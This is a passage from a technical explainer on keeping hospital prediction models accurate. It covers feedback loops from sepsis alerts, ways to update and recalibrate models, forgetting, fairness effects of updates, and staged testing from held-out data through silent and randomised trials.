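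Published accuracy figures from other hospitals are scarce and hard to interpret. The review *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* found that most studies of sepsis models in use did not report the models' accuracy after release. Of the three that did, one found an improvement and two found marked declines. A decline could mean that patients or practice had changed, or that staff had acted on the model's warnings and prevented sepsis.

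Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much a model's performance can appear to decline when the model hasn't changed, using a published model that runs on health records. When simulated staff treated more of the patients it flagged, its measured AUROC fell, and it fell further as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In a further simulation, raising the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points made sensitivity look about 40% lower and the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower. Hospitals can get better estimates by withholding some alerts at random or by estimating what would have happened without them.

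### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to leave flagged patients out of the retraining data. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, this came closest to the ideal of removing only the wrong labels. Dropping a random selection of patients recorded as positive worked nearly as well, but dropping those with the lowest scores did worse. Dropping all flagged patients also did best on the Boston data in 2022.

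Removing flagged patients also removes most of the useful cases. On the example ward, removing the 200 flagged patients leaves 800, only 20 of whom have sepsis. The new data would contain a fifth of the sepsis cases, and 2.5% of patients would have sepsis instead of 10%. A model trained on these data alone would greatly underestimate risk and would learn about sepsis only from the patients the previous model missed. Adam and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original training data, but a hospital that bought its model may not have those data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses the more general problem of labels that are available for only some people. It shows that retraining only on those people can misguide the updates, so that the model may never settle on a stable version.

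Colacci and colleagues tried a narrower version that removes only flagged patients who did not have the outcome, and they report that it may help. On the example ward with the self-defeating loop, it would keep the 40 flagged patients with sepsis and remove the other 160, who include the 40 prevented cases as well as all 120 genuine false alarms. Every flagged patient left in the new data would have sepsis, so a model trained only on these patients would learn that the danger signs make sepsis certain, although the true risk is 40%. This version also keeps false alarms that staff recorded as cases.

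Some methods keep all the patients but give suspicious records less weight. On the Boston data, the best of these in Adam and colleagues' 2022 study came second to dropping flagged patients. It needs a set of patients with reliable labels, and when there was no feedback loop, it produced a worse model than ordinary retraining because it slowed learning from new data.

A hospital can lose fewer training cases if it records which alerts staff acted on. If they acted on 100 of 200 alerts, it can remove those patients and keep the other 100. But staff are likely to act on alerts for the sickest patients, so the remaining patients would be healthier than flagged patients typically are. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the people whom predictions affect. According to the study, a hospital without such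 tracking would have to stop using its model until it had a tracking system, or every flagged patient might become unsuitable for training.

A model's predictions can get worse if it is given this record as an extra input to help it distinguish treated from untreated patients. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, models relied too heavily on the new input, and retrained models did worse on later patients. Ansari and colleagues explain why this can happen. Doctors mostly treat patients who are already very ill, so a model learns to associate treatment with high risk. When an alert leads to early antibiotics, the patient's risk falls but the model's estimate rises. To separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons for giving it, a developer needs data on every factor that influenced the doctors' decisions, and ordinary prediction models rarely include them all.

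Another version feeds the predictions shown to staff back into the model. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a simulation in which this greatly improved accuracy in some conditions. But the results depended heavily on the rule that turned predictions into treatment, and a model optimized only for accuracy may lead to too much or too little treatment.

The hospital can also stop updating the model. A frozen model can't learn from labels altered by its own predictions, and in Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation it outperformed a model retrained on such labels. But drift will still make it less accurate, and when predictions didn't affect the labels, it did much worse than the updated model. Freezing the model doesn't protect the records either, because staff still act on its alerts, and any model later trained on those records will learn from the altered labels.

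*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. The more patients an alert saves, the less a hospital can learn from its records about what would have happened to them without it. A hospital should therefore estimate the size of the loop before choosing a remedy, as the Toronto team did. If alerts rarely change what happens to patients or what staff record, retraining on all the data, including the original training set, may do little harm. If they often do, the hospital needs to know which patients they affected, which it can reliably determine only if it has kept the log since the model went into use.

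## Updating a model without making it worse

If a hospital's labels are sound enough to learn from, it must next decide how much of the model to change. A team can adjust only the alert threshold, or it can update every weight with each new patient. Larger changes can fix more kinds of problems, but they need more data and can break parts of the model that worked. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for researchers, repeats an older rule that a team should measure the existing model's performance on new patients before updating it. Without that measurement, the team can't tell whether the model needs fixing or which change would fix it.

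### From a new threshold to continuous learning

| Update | What it repairs | Data it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many or too few alerts | Enough confirmed cases to measure sensitivity at the new threshold | The displayed risks stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Enough to estimate one or two numbers | One correction may not suit every group |
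| Refit | Predictors whose link to the outcome has changed | Enough to estimate every weight | The model fits chance patterns in a small batch |
| Fine-tune | The same, in a neural network that is costly to retrain | A recent batch, plus old cases to check against | The model forgets |
| Learn continuously | Fast changes | A steady supply of prompt, reliable labels | Bad data affect patients before anyone tests the new version |

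In the earlier example, sepsis falls from 10% of patients to 5%, so a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of 24%. If the hospital alerts staff at a predicted risk of 10%, it can raise the threshold to 19% to stop alerts for patients whose true risk is below 10%, without retraining the model. But a doctor who opens the record of the patient with a 24% risk will still see 40%.

Recalibration corrects the displayed risk as well. It works on the log odds, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk:

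new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The team estimates a and b from recent patients whose outcomes it knows. On this ward only the overall level of the predictions is wrong, so b stays at 1 and a is −0.75. A predicted risk of 40% has log odds of −0.41. Adding −0.75 gives −1.16, which converts back to 24%. Even with only a to estimate, a small batch leaves uncertainty. If 50 septic patients are expected, chance could easily produce 40 or 60, which would shift a by about 0.2 up or down.

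If the predicted risks are also too extreme, as they were in Kopanitsa's four systems, b falls below 1. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, notes that when a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are inaccurate, simple recalibration often works about as well as re-estimating the weights. It works less well when the change affects only some patients. If sepsis has become rarer on medical wards alone, applying the same correction to everyone will make the predictions for surgical patients too low.

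Refitting re-estimates the weight of each predictor, whereas recalibration scales all the weights by the same factor. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares the two on a model that predicts whether couples will have a baby through IVF. The original model gave a weight of 0.216 to ICSI, a form of IVF in which staff inject a sperm into the egg. Recalibration shrank this weight by about a quarter, to 0.161. Refitting changed it to −0.006, because the type of treatment made almost no difference to the prediction in the new patients.

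Refitting a model requires data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured this requirement on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated updating it every quarter until 2015, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter. They tested each version on the following quarter's patients.

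| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.791 | −0.754 |
| Intercept only, latest quarter | 1 | 0.605 | 0.758 | −0.472 |
| Intercept and slope, latest quarter | 2 | 0.601 | 0.771 | −0.451 |
| Refit, latest quarter | 15 | 0.570 | 0.021 | −1.835 |
| Refit, latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.602 | 0.761 | −0.504 |

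One quarter of data contained four deaths for each parameter the refitted model had to estimate. The resulting slope of 0.021 means that its predicted risks had almost no relation to the true ones. Refitting on eight quarters fixed most of the problem, but refitting never did better than recalibration. The test conditions favoured recalibration, because the main change in these years was a fall in the death rate from 17.8% to 13.2%, which correcting the intercept is well suited to handle. Refitting would help more at a hospital where the meaning of the predictors had changed.

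Neural networks can have millions of weights, so teams often fine-tune them, starting from the existing weights and training briefly on new cases. A continuously learning system does this with each case or each day's cases. It could adapt to a sudden change sooner than a model updated only at each release, but only if labels arrive promptly, and confirmed sepsis diagnoses often don't. With no pause for testing, one faulty laboratory export could change the model before anyone noticed.

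### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that trains on new cases can lose skills it learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same weights for both, and nothing in the new data stops training from changing them in ways that worsen its performance on the old cases.

Suppose the example hospital closes its surgical wards for three months and fine-tunes the sepsis model on the remaining patients. On medical wards, the model now finds 69 of 70 cases, up from 64. When the surgical wards reopen, it finds only 12 of 30 cases there, down from 16. The hospital-wide total still rises, from 80 to 81 of 100. Guan and colleagues point out that forgetting harms future patients who resemble the forgotten ones, and that rare conditions and small groups are especially at risk.

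In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a neural network that predicts death within two weeks. As they fine-tuned the model on more data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals consistently fell. Training for longer at each update also led to forgetting.

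The most direct defence is *replay*, mixing old cases into each new batch. The eight-quarter refit in the lung study is a simple form of it, since seven of the eight quarters were old data. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, found that replay does not need much old data. They used records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided the data into six batches by date and retrained a logistic regression after each one. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of about 0.65, and retraining on a random sample of past data no bigger than one batch gave about 0.64. Retraining on the latest batch alone gave about 0.61, no better than leaving the model unchanged. All of these scores are low, so the ranking of the methods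 is more informative than their accuracy.

A hospital that doesn't have the old records can penalise large weight changes instead. Training minimises the error on new cases plus a penalty, λ × (new weight − old weight)², summed over the weights. Suppose the old weight for raised lactate is 0.8 and the new data alone would give 0.2. If the error grows with the squared distance from 0.2, a λ of 1 gives 0.5 and a λ of 3 gives 0.65. Elastic weight consolidation also makes the penalty larger for the weights that mattered most to the old task. If λ is too high, the model can't adapt, so the team has to find a good value by testing on both old and new patients. *Freezing* is the extreme version, in which some weights can't change at all. When Subasri and colleagues adapted a model to one hospital, they froze every layer except the last.

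A third defence is to admit only selected new cases. Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Robust by Design*, tried this on a model trained on 9,674 images to classify kidney images from patients with lupus. Their system accepted a new image only if it resembled the training images and the model was confident about it. The system then retrained with the image, using the model's own prediction as the label, and kept the new version if no performance measure had worsened by more than 5%.

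They tested only five images, one at a time. Each time, AUROC rose slightly but sensitivity fell, in the worst case from about 62.6% to 59.9%. That is a relative fall of 4.35%, so it passed. One image among thousands probably didn't cause the drop, since random steps in retraining can shift results by themselves. But each new version has to be compared with the original, because five such falls in a row would all pass if each version were compared only with the one before, and together they would take sensitivity to about 50%.

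Selecting confident, familiar cases also excludes the patients the model could learn most from, as Daouk and colleagues acknowledge. The Toronto results give another reason for doubt, since updating on all patients worked better there than updating only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly. The intake checks described earlier are a safer filter because they hold back doubtful labels rather than unusual patients.

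### Updating on a schedule or when the data change

The simplest policy is to update at fixed intervals. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares nine intervals in a five-year simulation at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, where about 38 children a day needed admission. The researchers measured the error in the model's forecasts of daily admissions.

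| Retraining | Average error in daily admissions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.7 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.7 | 0.842 |
| Yearly | 4.1 | 0.837 |
| Every two years | 3.9 | 0.831 |
| Never | 7.7 | 0.822 |

Monthly retraining was statistically no worse than weekly and needed a quarter of the computing. Computing was not much of an obstacle, since a full cycle took about five minutes on four high-end processors. The hospital also learned quickly whether each child had been admitted, whereas most clinical outcomes are harder to label. Retraining every two years did slightly better than retraining every year, perhaps because of the timing of the updates. A schedule helps most when an update happens to come soon after a change, which the hospital can't arrange.

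A drift-triggered policy updates the model only when a test detects a change. Subasri and colleagues trained their mortality model on patients from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. Their detector ran data from earlier and recent patients through a model trained on the earlier data, then tested whether the two sets of outputs differed by more than chance would explain. It checked a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, and it did not need patient outcomes.

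In separate tests on older data, the detector found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. It also found none over the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole, but it did find shifts in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

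Drift-triggered updates improved performance more than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, although the article's main text doesn't give the size of the difference. The best settings were a 120-day updating window, a 60-day lookback to allow for late outcomes, a test on 1,000 hospital stays and a p-value threshold of 0.01. The researchers seem to have tuned these settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. They advise other hospitals to find their own settings.

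In one study, triggered updating reportedly raised AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic (standard deviation 0.02, p = 0.007). Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have scored 0.56 at most, close to guessing. Yet the same model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the diagnostic groups. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint, and the finding that updating helped is more credible than the reported size of the gain.

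This detector can't identify concept drift because it doesn't use outcomes. Triggers that use outcomes can, but they do so later. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a test on a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led the team to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice, which left it better calibrated than a model retrained every year. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports a similar system for COVID-19 patients in New York. It checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check every 500 patients, and updated the models only if the error exceeded a set limit. The updated models always outperformed the original versions.

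Testing first doesn't guarantee a better choice, though. Schnellinger and colleagues also tried a statistical procedure that selected no update, recalibration or a refit each quarter. It made half as many updates as a fixed quarterly schedule, but five of them were refits, each on a single quarter's data, and the final AUROC was 0.575. Recalibrating every quarter without testing did better. A hospital could combine the two policies by checking calibration every month, recalibrating when the error passes a limit, and refitting only when it has enough new cases. Before updating, it should also check whether the alerts themselves are preventing the outcome.

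### Patients who lose when the average improves

An update can make a model better overall and much worse for one group. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, examined the effect of adding laboratory results to a hospital model that previously didn't use them. They used 78,475 emergency visits by 50,323 patients to one American academic hospital between 2020 and 2022. The model predicted whether each patient would be admitted three hours after they arrived, when 83% of visits had laboratory results. The researchers compared the expanded model with one retrained on the same patients using only the old inputs.

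Adding laboratory results raised AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. A list of the 20% of patients at highest risk then included 38.4% of all admitted patients, up from 35.9%. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share on the list fell from 18.8% to 4.2%, or from about 167 to 38 of the 889 in a typical test set.

Much of the loss happened because the model learned that untested patients were less likely to be admitted. Doctors had usually tested the sicker patients, and only 23% of the untested ones were admitted, compared with 45% overall. The expanded model therefore lowered its estimates for untested patients. These estimates were better calibrated than before, but the model was no better at ranking the untested patients against each other, so the sick ones moved down the list with the rest. The weights on the old inputs also changed. The weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41,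 probably because laboratory results now carried some of the same information, and untested patients had no results to make up for the lower weight.

The researchers tried several repairs:

| Version | AUROC | Admitted patients without laboratory results caught |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on old inputs | 0.767 | 18.8% |
| Laboratory results added | 0.802 | 4.2% |
| Penalty on moving weights away from the retrained model | 0.799 | 6.4% |
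| Old model frozen, laboratory term added | 0.797 | 7.3% |
| Results hidden for 30% of tested patients in training | 0.797 | 8.4% |
| Training that rewards keeping correctly ordered pairs | 0.790 | 11.3% |
| Old model's scores kept for untested patients | 0.798 | 13.9% |
| Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients | 0.802 | 18.7% |

Even freezing the old model hardly helped, because it kept the untested patients in their old order but the tested patients still moved ahead of them. Separate thresholds worked because they reserved the same share of the list for untested patients as before, without changing the new scores. The list still included 38.1% of all admitted patients, almost as many as without them.

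The repair was less complete for some patients. Among untested Black patients who needed admission, the model retrained on old inputs caught 14.2%, the expanded model caught 3.9%, and the expanded model with separate thresholds caught 11.7%. Separate thresholds reserve places for a group but don't determine which of its patients get them. They also preserve any unfairness in how the old list divided its places between groups, so clinicians have to decide what share each group should get.

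The results held on 100,000 visits to a second hospital, where the share caught fell from 22.6% to 4.9% and separate thresholds restored it to 22.4%. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before training any model there, which makes a chance finding unlikely. The loss was smaller when the model predicted intensive care or death. Both studies are simulations on past records, so they show missed alerts but not whether patients were harmed. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone.

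Recalibration can also change the gaps in performance between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models predicting death, readmission and pneumonia after 1.74 million operations on American veterans. They trained the models on 2013 data and recalibrated them whenever calibration worsened. Over the next ten years, they updated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. The updates affected overall performance more than the gaps by race and sex. When a gap was changing, an update sometimes closed it and sometimes widened it. Calibration across all patients triggered every update, so the process did not take the groups into account.

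The diabetes study gives a mixed picture of which update is fairest. These figures are the average gaps in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points:

| Update | Boys and girls | Older and younger | Caregivers with more and less education |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 25 |
| Latest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| Random sample of past data | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| All past data | 16 | 12 | 17 |

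Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age, but the same method produced the smallest gap between boys and girls. The study had 496 participants spread over four datasets, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Never updating the model also did badly on most of the comparisons, so it doesn't protect fairness either.

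In their patient-level results, predictions were unstable from one version to the next for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. If an update changes a child's risk category when nothing about the child has changed, the family has reason to distrust the tool. The researchers also let the system withhold predictions for cases unlike its training data. This often improved accuracy on the rest, but the system frequently withheld predictions for 8.4% of lower-income participants and 5.3% of higher-income ones.

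### Updates the hospital did not make

Many hospital products now run on another company's language model. If that company replaces the model, the product's answers may change even though its name, screens and instructions stay the same. The hospital may find out only when staff notice the different answers.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of the language models themselves. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered questions from a training exam for American radiologists twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been improvements or ordinary variation. Guan and colleagues also cite a broader evaluation in which GPT-4 became worse at following instructions over time. That would matter to a product that relies on a long, fixed prompt, such as one telling the model never to omit an allergy.

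Newer models can also help, as they did for Hyperscribe's notes, so refusing every upgrade would be a mistake. The clearest clinical example of an outside update causing trouble is still the mammography software update that tripled a breast-screening AI's recalls, and that update involved no language model.

Hospitals often can't repair a supplier's model themselves. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) warn in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that licences may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and that poor documentation can make it impractical even where the licence allows it. They want suppliers to publish their maintenance plans and tell all customers about new versions. They describe a banner on the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator that announces recent updates, prepares users for changed predictions and asks them to report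 concerns.

A model's results can change suddenly even when the supplier isn't responsible. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff using a suicide-risk model had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136. The hospital had extended the model to a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the figure was still about 22.

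To separate these causes, a hospital needs a record of which model version produced each answer. Its contract should require the supplier to name the version, give notice before replacing it and keep the old one available for a time, so that the hospital can run its fixed reference set through both. The hospital should first run the set through the old version twice on the same day to measure ordinary variation. If 8 of 200 answers differ between those two runs and 50 differ after the replacement, roughly 40 have changed for reasons beyond chance, and clinicians can read all 50 to see which got worse.

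## Testing before the system is used on patients

Comparing two versions on a fixed reference set shows which answers changed, but not whether either version is accurate enough to use. To find out, a team runs a series of tests before release, starting with those that need the fewest resources. Each later test is closer to conditions on the ward.

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
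| Held-out data | Patients the model has not trained on | Other years and other hospitals |
| Later data, same site | Changes over time | Other hospitals |
| Other sites | Different patients, equipment and habits | Accuracy in the hospital that wants to use it |
| Local validation | That hospital's own past patients | Whether the data arrive in time in live use |
| Silent trial | Live data at the moment of prediction | What staff do with the output |
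| Prospective study or randomised trial | Staff who act on the output | Whether later versions work as well |

### From held-out data to local records

Developers usually set aside some patients, say one in five, and test the model on them after training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training cases or learned patterns that apply to new patients. The team has to divide the data by patient rather than by visit, or one person's visits can end up in both the training and test sets and make the model look better than it is.

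Held-out patients come from the same hospital and years as the training patients, so their records contain the same misleading clues. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites evidence from about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Models that used only administrative data and records of care-team activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published results of models with the full record. A sepsis model can also score well by using blood culture orders, because doctors order these tests for patients they already suspect of having sepsis. An alert based on such an order gives the doctor no new information. According to *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024), the original Epic Sepsis Model seems to have used antibiotic orders as an input.

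To check for this, the team can count only the alerts that came before anyone suspected an infection. If 50 of the example model's 80 correct alerts came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, the model gave an early warning in only 30 of 100 cases.

Next, the team trains the model on patients admitted before a certain date and tests it on those admitted afterwards. This test covers changes between the two periods, such as a new analyser or guideline, but not those that come after release.

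Testing a model at other hospitals shows whether it depends on one hospital's practices. But Hellmeier and colleagues argue that a single outside test is unlikely to represent every hospital that might adopt the model. If sensitivity is 80%, 74% and 60% at three sites, the average is 71%, but a fourth hospital can't tell which of the three it resembles. Even one outside test is uncommon. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, found external or multicentre validation in 5.5% of the records it charted and randomised evaluation in 5.8%.

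The fourth hospital can test the model on its own past patients, which is called local validation. Hellmeier and colleagues, some of whom work for the company x-cardiac, recommend doing this at every site, adjusting the model to local data where possible, and repeating both steps at intervals. They add that this is practical only if the hospital can obtain confirmed diagnoses with reasonable effort. A hospital that adjusts the model also has to set aside some local patients for testing, or it will test the model on data used to train it.

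### How many patients a test needs

Only patients who have sepsis count towards sensitivity, so the number of cases limits how precise a test can be. Suppose the team expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence:

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate. If 10% of patients have the condition, the team needs about 2,460 patients to find 246 cases. If 1% have it, the team needs about 24,600.

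| Margin of error | Cases | Patients if 10% have the condition | Patients if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 620 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 68,300 |

A hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month would need two and a half months to collect 2,460 patients. It would need two years for the rarer condition, and by then its patients and practices may have changed. Estimates for subgroups also take longer. If 30% of septic patients are on surgical wards, an equally precise estimate for those wards requires about 820 septic patients across the hospital, or 8,200 patients in total.

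A team can save time by testing the model on past patients known to have had sepsis and an equal number who did not. This works for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but it inflates the share of alerts that are correct. In such a test set, 86% of the example model's alerts would be correct, compared with 40% on the ward.

### Silent trials

All the tests so far use past records, which are tidier than live ones. For example, a lactate result that arrived at 9:30 may be recorded under 8:00, when a nurse drew the blood. A retrospective test of the model's 8:30 prediction could then use a value that nobody had yet. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, list this kind of error among the faults that a silent trial can catch. The trial also measures how many eligible patients the system finds, how often it fails to run, and whether its answers arrive in time to be useful.

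*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that run automatically on heart angiograms (X-ray films of the coronary arteries) at the Montreal Heart Institute. In about six weeks of live running, 92 of 607 jobs failed (15%), all because the study did not contain the type of images the model needed. A retrospective test that starts from usable images would not detect these failures. At the same failure rate, a silent trial that needs 2,460 scored patients would have to enrol about 2,900.

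The team should fix the model and the alert threshold before the trial starts, because changing them partway through would turn the trial into more training. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes a system whose thresholds were chosen on past cases and applied unchanged to consecutive new ones. The team should also report results by month, because an overall average can hide a decline. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* gives monthly results for a six-month silent run on 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital.

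Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. One of the most detailed recent examples is a system for patients who take immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. The system uses a language model to read clinical notes and record six of these side effects, along with their severity and likely cause. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested it on 263 past notes that experts had labelled, then ran it silently on 884 new notes over three months in 2025.

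The F1 score is twice the number of cases found, divided by the number flagged plus the number of true cases. For the ward of 1,000, it is 2 × 80 / (200 + 100), or 0.53. For current side effects, the system's F1 score was 0.92 on the past notes and 0.72 in the silent trial. For past side effects, it was 0.91 and 0.79. The system's severity grades matched the human reviewers' grades in only 62% of the new notes.

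Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in documentation and case mix. A change in case mix can lower F1 even if the system recognises side effects as well as before. For example, if sepsis cases on the ward fall from 100 to 50, F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.37 with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The silent-trial score also pools labels for severity, cause and certainty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the system scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on each of these labels in the retrospective test, so pooling alone can't explain the drop. A hospital that relied on the 0.92 score would have overestimated the system's performance.

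In a silent trial, staff don't see the system's output, so the trial can't show whether they would follow good advice or resist bad advice. But hidden alerts also can't start a feedback loop, which makes the measured accuracy easier to interpret.

### Prospective studies and randomised trials

A randomised trial can distinguish the effect of a system in use from the effects of other changes at the hospital, because chance decides who works with the system and who works without it. Comparing outcomes before and after turning the system on is the simplest test, but if the hospital also hired more nurses that month, the comparison can't separate the two effects.

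Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent trial with a randomised crossover study. Seventeen clinical research staff each reviewed 20 notes, half with the system's help and half without. The researchers randomised which notes came with help and the order of review. With the system's help, the median time per note fell from 7.1 minutes to 4.0, a reduction of 43.5%. The odds of a complete match with the experts' labels rose by 45%, although the confidence interval (1% to 108%) only just excludes no effect.

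Staff did not become clearly better at grading severity. Of the 14 whose accuracy differed between the two conditions, eight did better with help and six did worse, which is about what chance would produce (p = 0.79). Yet their agreement with one another on current grades rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If people who see the same suggestion agree more without grading more accurately, some of them are probably making the same mistakes. A hospital that measured quality by agreement between staff would have missed this.

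The study supports the claim that the system saves time, but it can't show that patients benefit, because the staff were reviewing notes, not treating patients. *AI as an intervention* argues that the ideal evaluation measures outcomes that matter to patients, and treats silent trials as a way to prepare for an expensive randomised trial.

A trial is expensive mostly because it needs so many patients. Suppose 20% of septic patients die and the hospital hopes early alerts will cut this to 16%. A trial needs about 1,440 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of patients have sepsis, that is nearly 29,000 admissions. The trial would also have to randomise whole wards, since nurses who see alerts for some patients may start to watch the others more closely, and randomising wards usually requires still more patients.

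### Testing how the system learns

All of these tests evaluate a single version of the model. If the hospital updates the model every month, the version used on patients admitted a year after release will not have existed during the tests. The team therefore also has to test the procedure that produces new versions, including its data checks, training method and rule for accepting or rejecting an update. Testing this procedure matters most when the model learns continuously. Hellmeier and colleagues consider continuous learning impractical for now, partly because it makes versions hard to track, and recommend updating the model in periodic batches instead.

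The most direct test is to replay the hospital's past:

1. Sort several years of records by the date on which each item became available. A sepsis diagnosis that took 10 days to confirm enters the replay 10 days after the prediction.
2. Train the first version on the earliest period and score the next month's patients.
3. Release that month's labels to the learning procedure as they come due, and let it update the model or refuse to.
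4. Repeat to the end, and score a locked copy of the first version on the same patients.
5. Run the replay again with faults added.

The five-year simulation at the Perth children's hospital described earlier was a replay of this kind, although it compared update schedules and did not add faults. For the sepsis model, the faults could be these:

| Fault | How to add it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
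| Drift | Raise every lactate result by 10% from one month onwards | How many months the system takes to recover |
| Wrong labels | Record a third of one month's sepsis cases as healthy | Whether the checks stop the batch |
| Feedback | Record half of the false alarms as sepsis | Whether false alarms grow with each update |

The team scores every version against the original labels, not the altered ones, and looks at the worst months as well as the average. For example, the updating model might average 82% sensitivity over 60 months, compared with 80% for the locked one, but fall below 60% in three of those months. The hospital would then need a better rule for rejecting updates before using the procedure on patients.

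Replays have two weaknesses. First, a team that keeps adjusting the procedure until it does well on the replay has fitted it to that history, so the team should hold back the final year of data and test on it only once. Second, the past patients received care that doctors chose without the model, so the replay contains no feedback from the model's influence on care except what the team adds. After the replay, the hospital can run a silent trial of two copies of the model, one locked and one updating, with their outputs hidden from clinicians. The trial adds live data, but neither copy influences care, so the updating copy may do better in the trial than after release.

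Testing the system's effect on patients in a trial is difficult when the system changes partway through. A common alternative to randomisation, the *regression discontinuity* design, compares patients just above and just below the threshold for treatment. If doctors refer only patients with a risk above 10%, those at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical apart from the referral, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the referral. But in a learning system, earlier patients' results change the scores and thresholds of later ones. Two patients with the same condition can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one came in March and the other in June.

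*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to cover this. The method calculates the score each patient would have received under the other versions of the model and threshold, then compares patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. In one simulation, a clinic refers patients to a heart-disease prevention programme that has room for 30% of them. The threshold starts at a 10% risk. After the first 400 patients, the clinic resets it every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%, and it settles at about 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold (confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), compared with a true effect of 24.7.

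The design works only if the threshold strictly decides who gets the treatment, which rules out a sepsis alert that staff can ignore. Its estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. The hospital must also keep every version of the system so that it can run old versions on new patients. So far the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

### The FDA's proposal for generative systems

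A question to a language model can have many acceptable answers, so counting right and wrong answers isn't enough. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, outlines an approach based on how doctors are assessed. Examiners can't test a trainee on every possible patient, so they test knowledge and then supervise practice.

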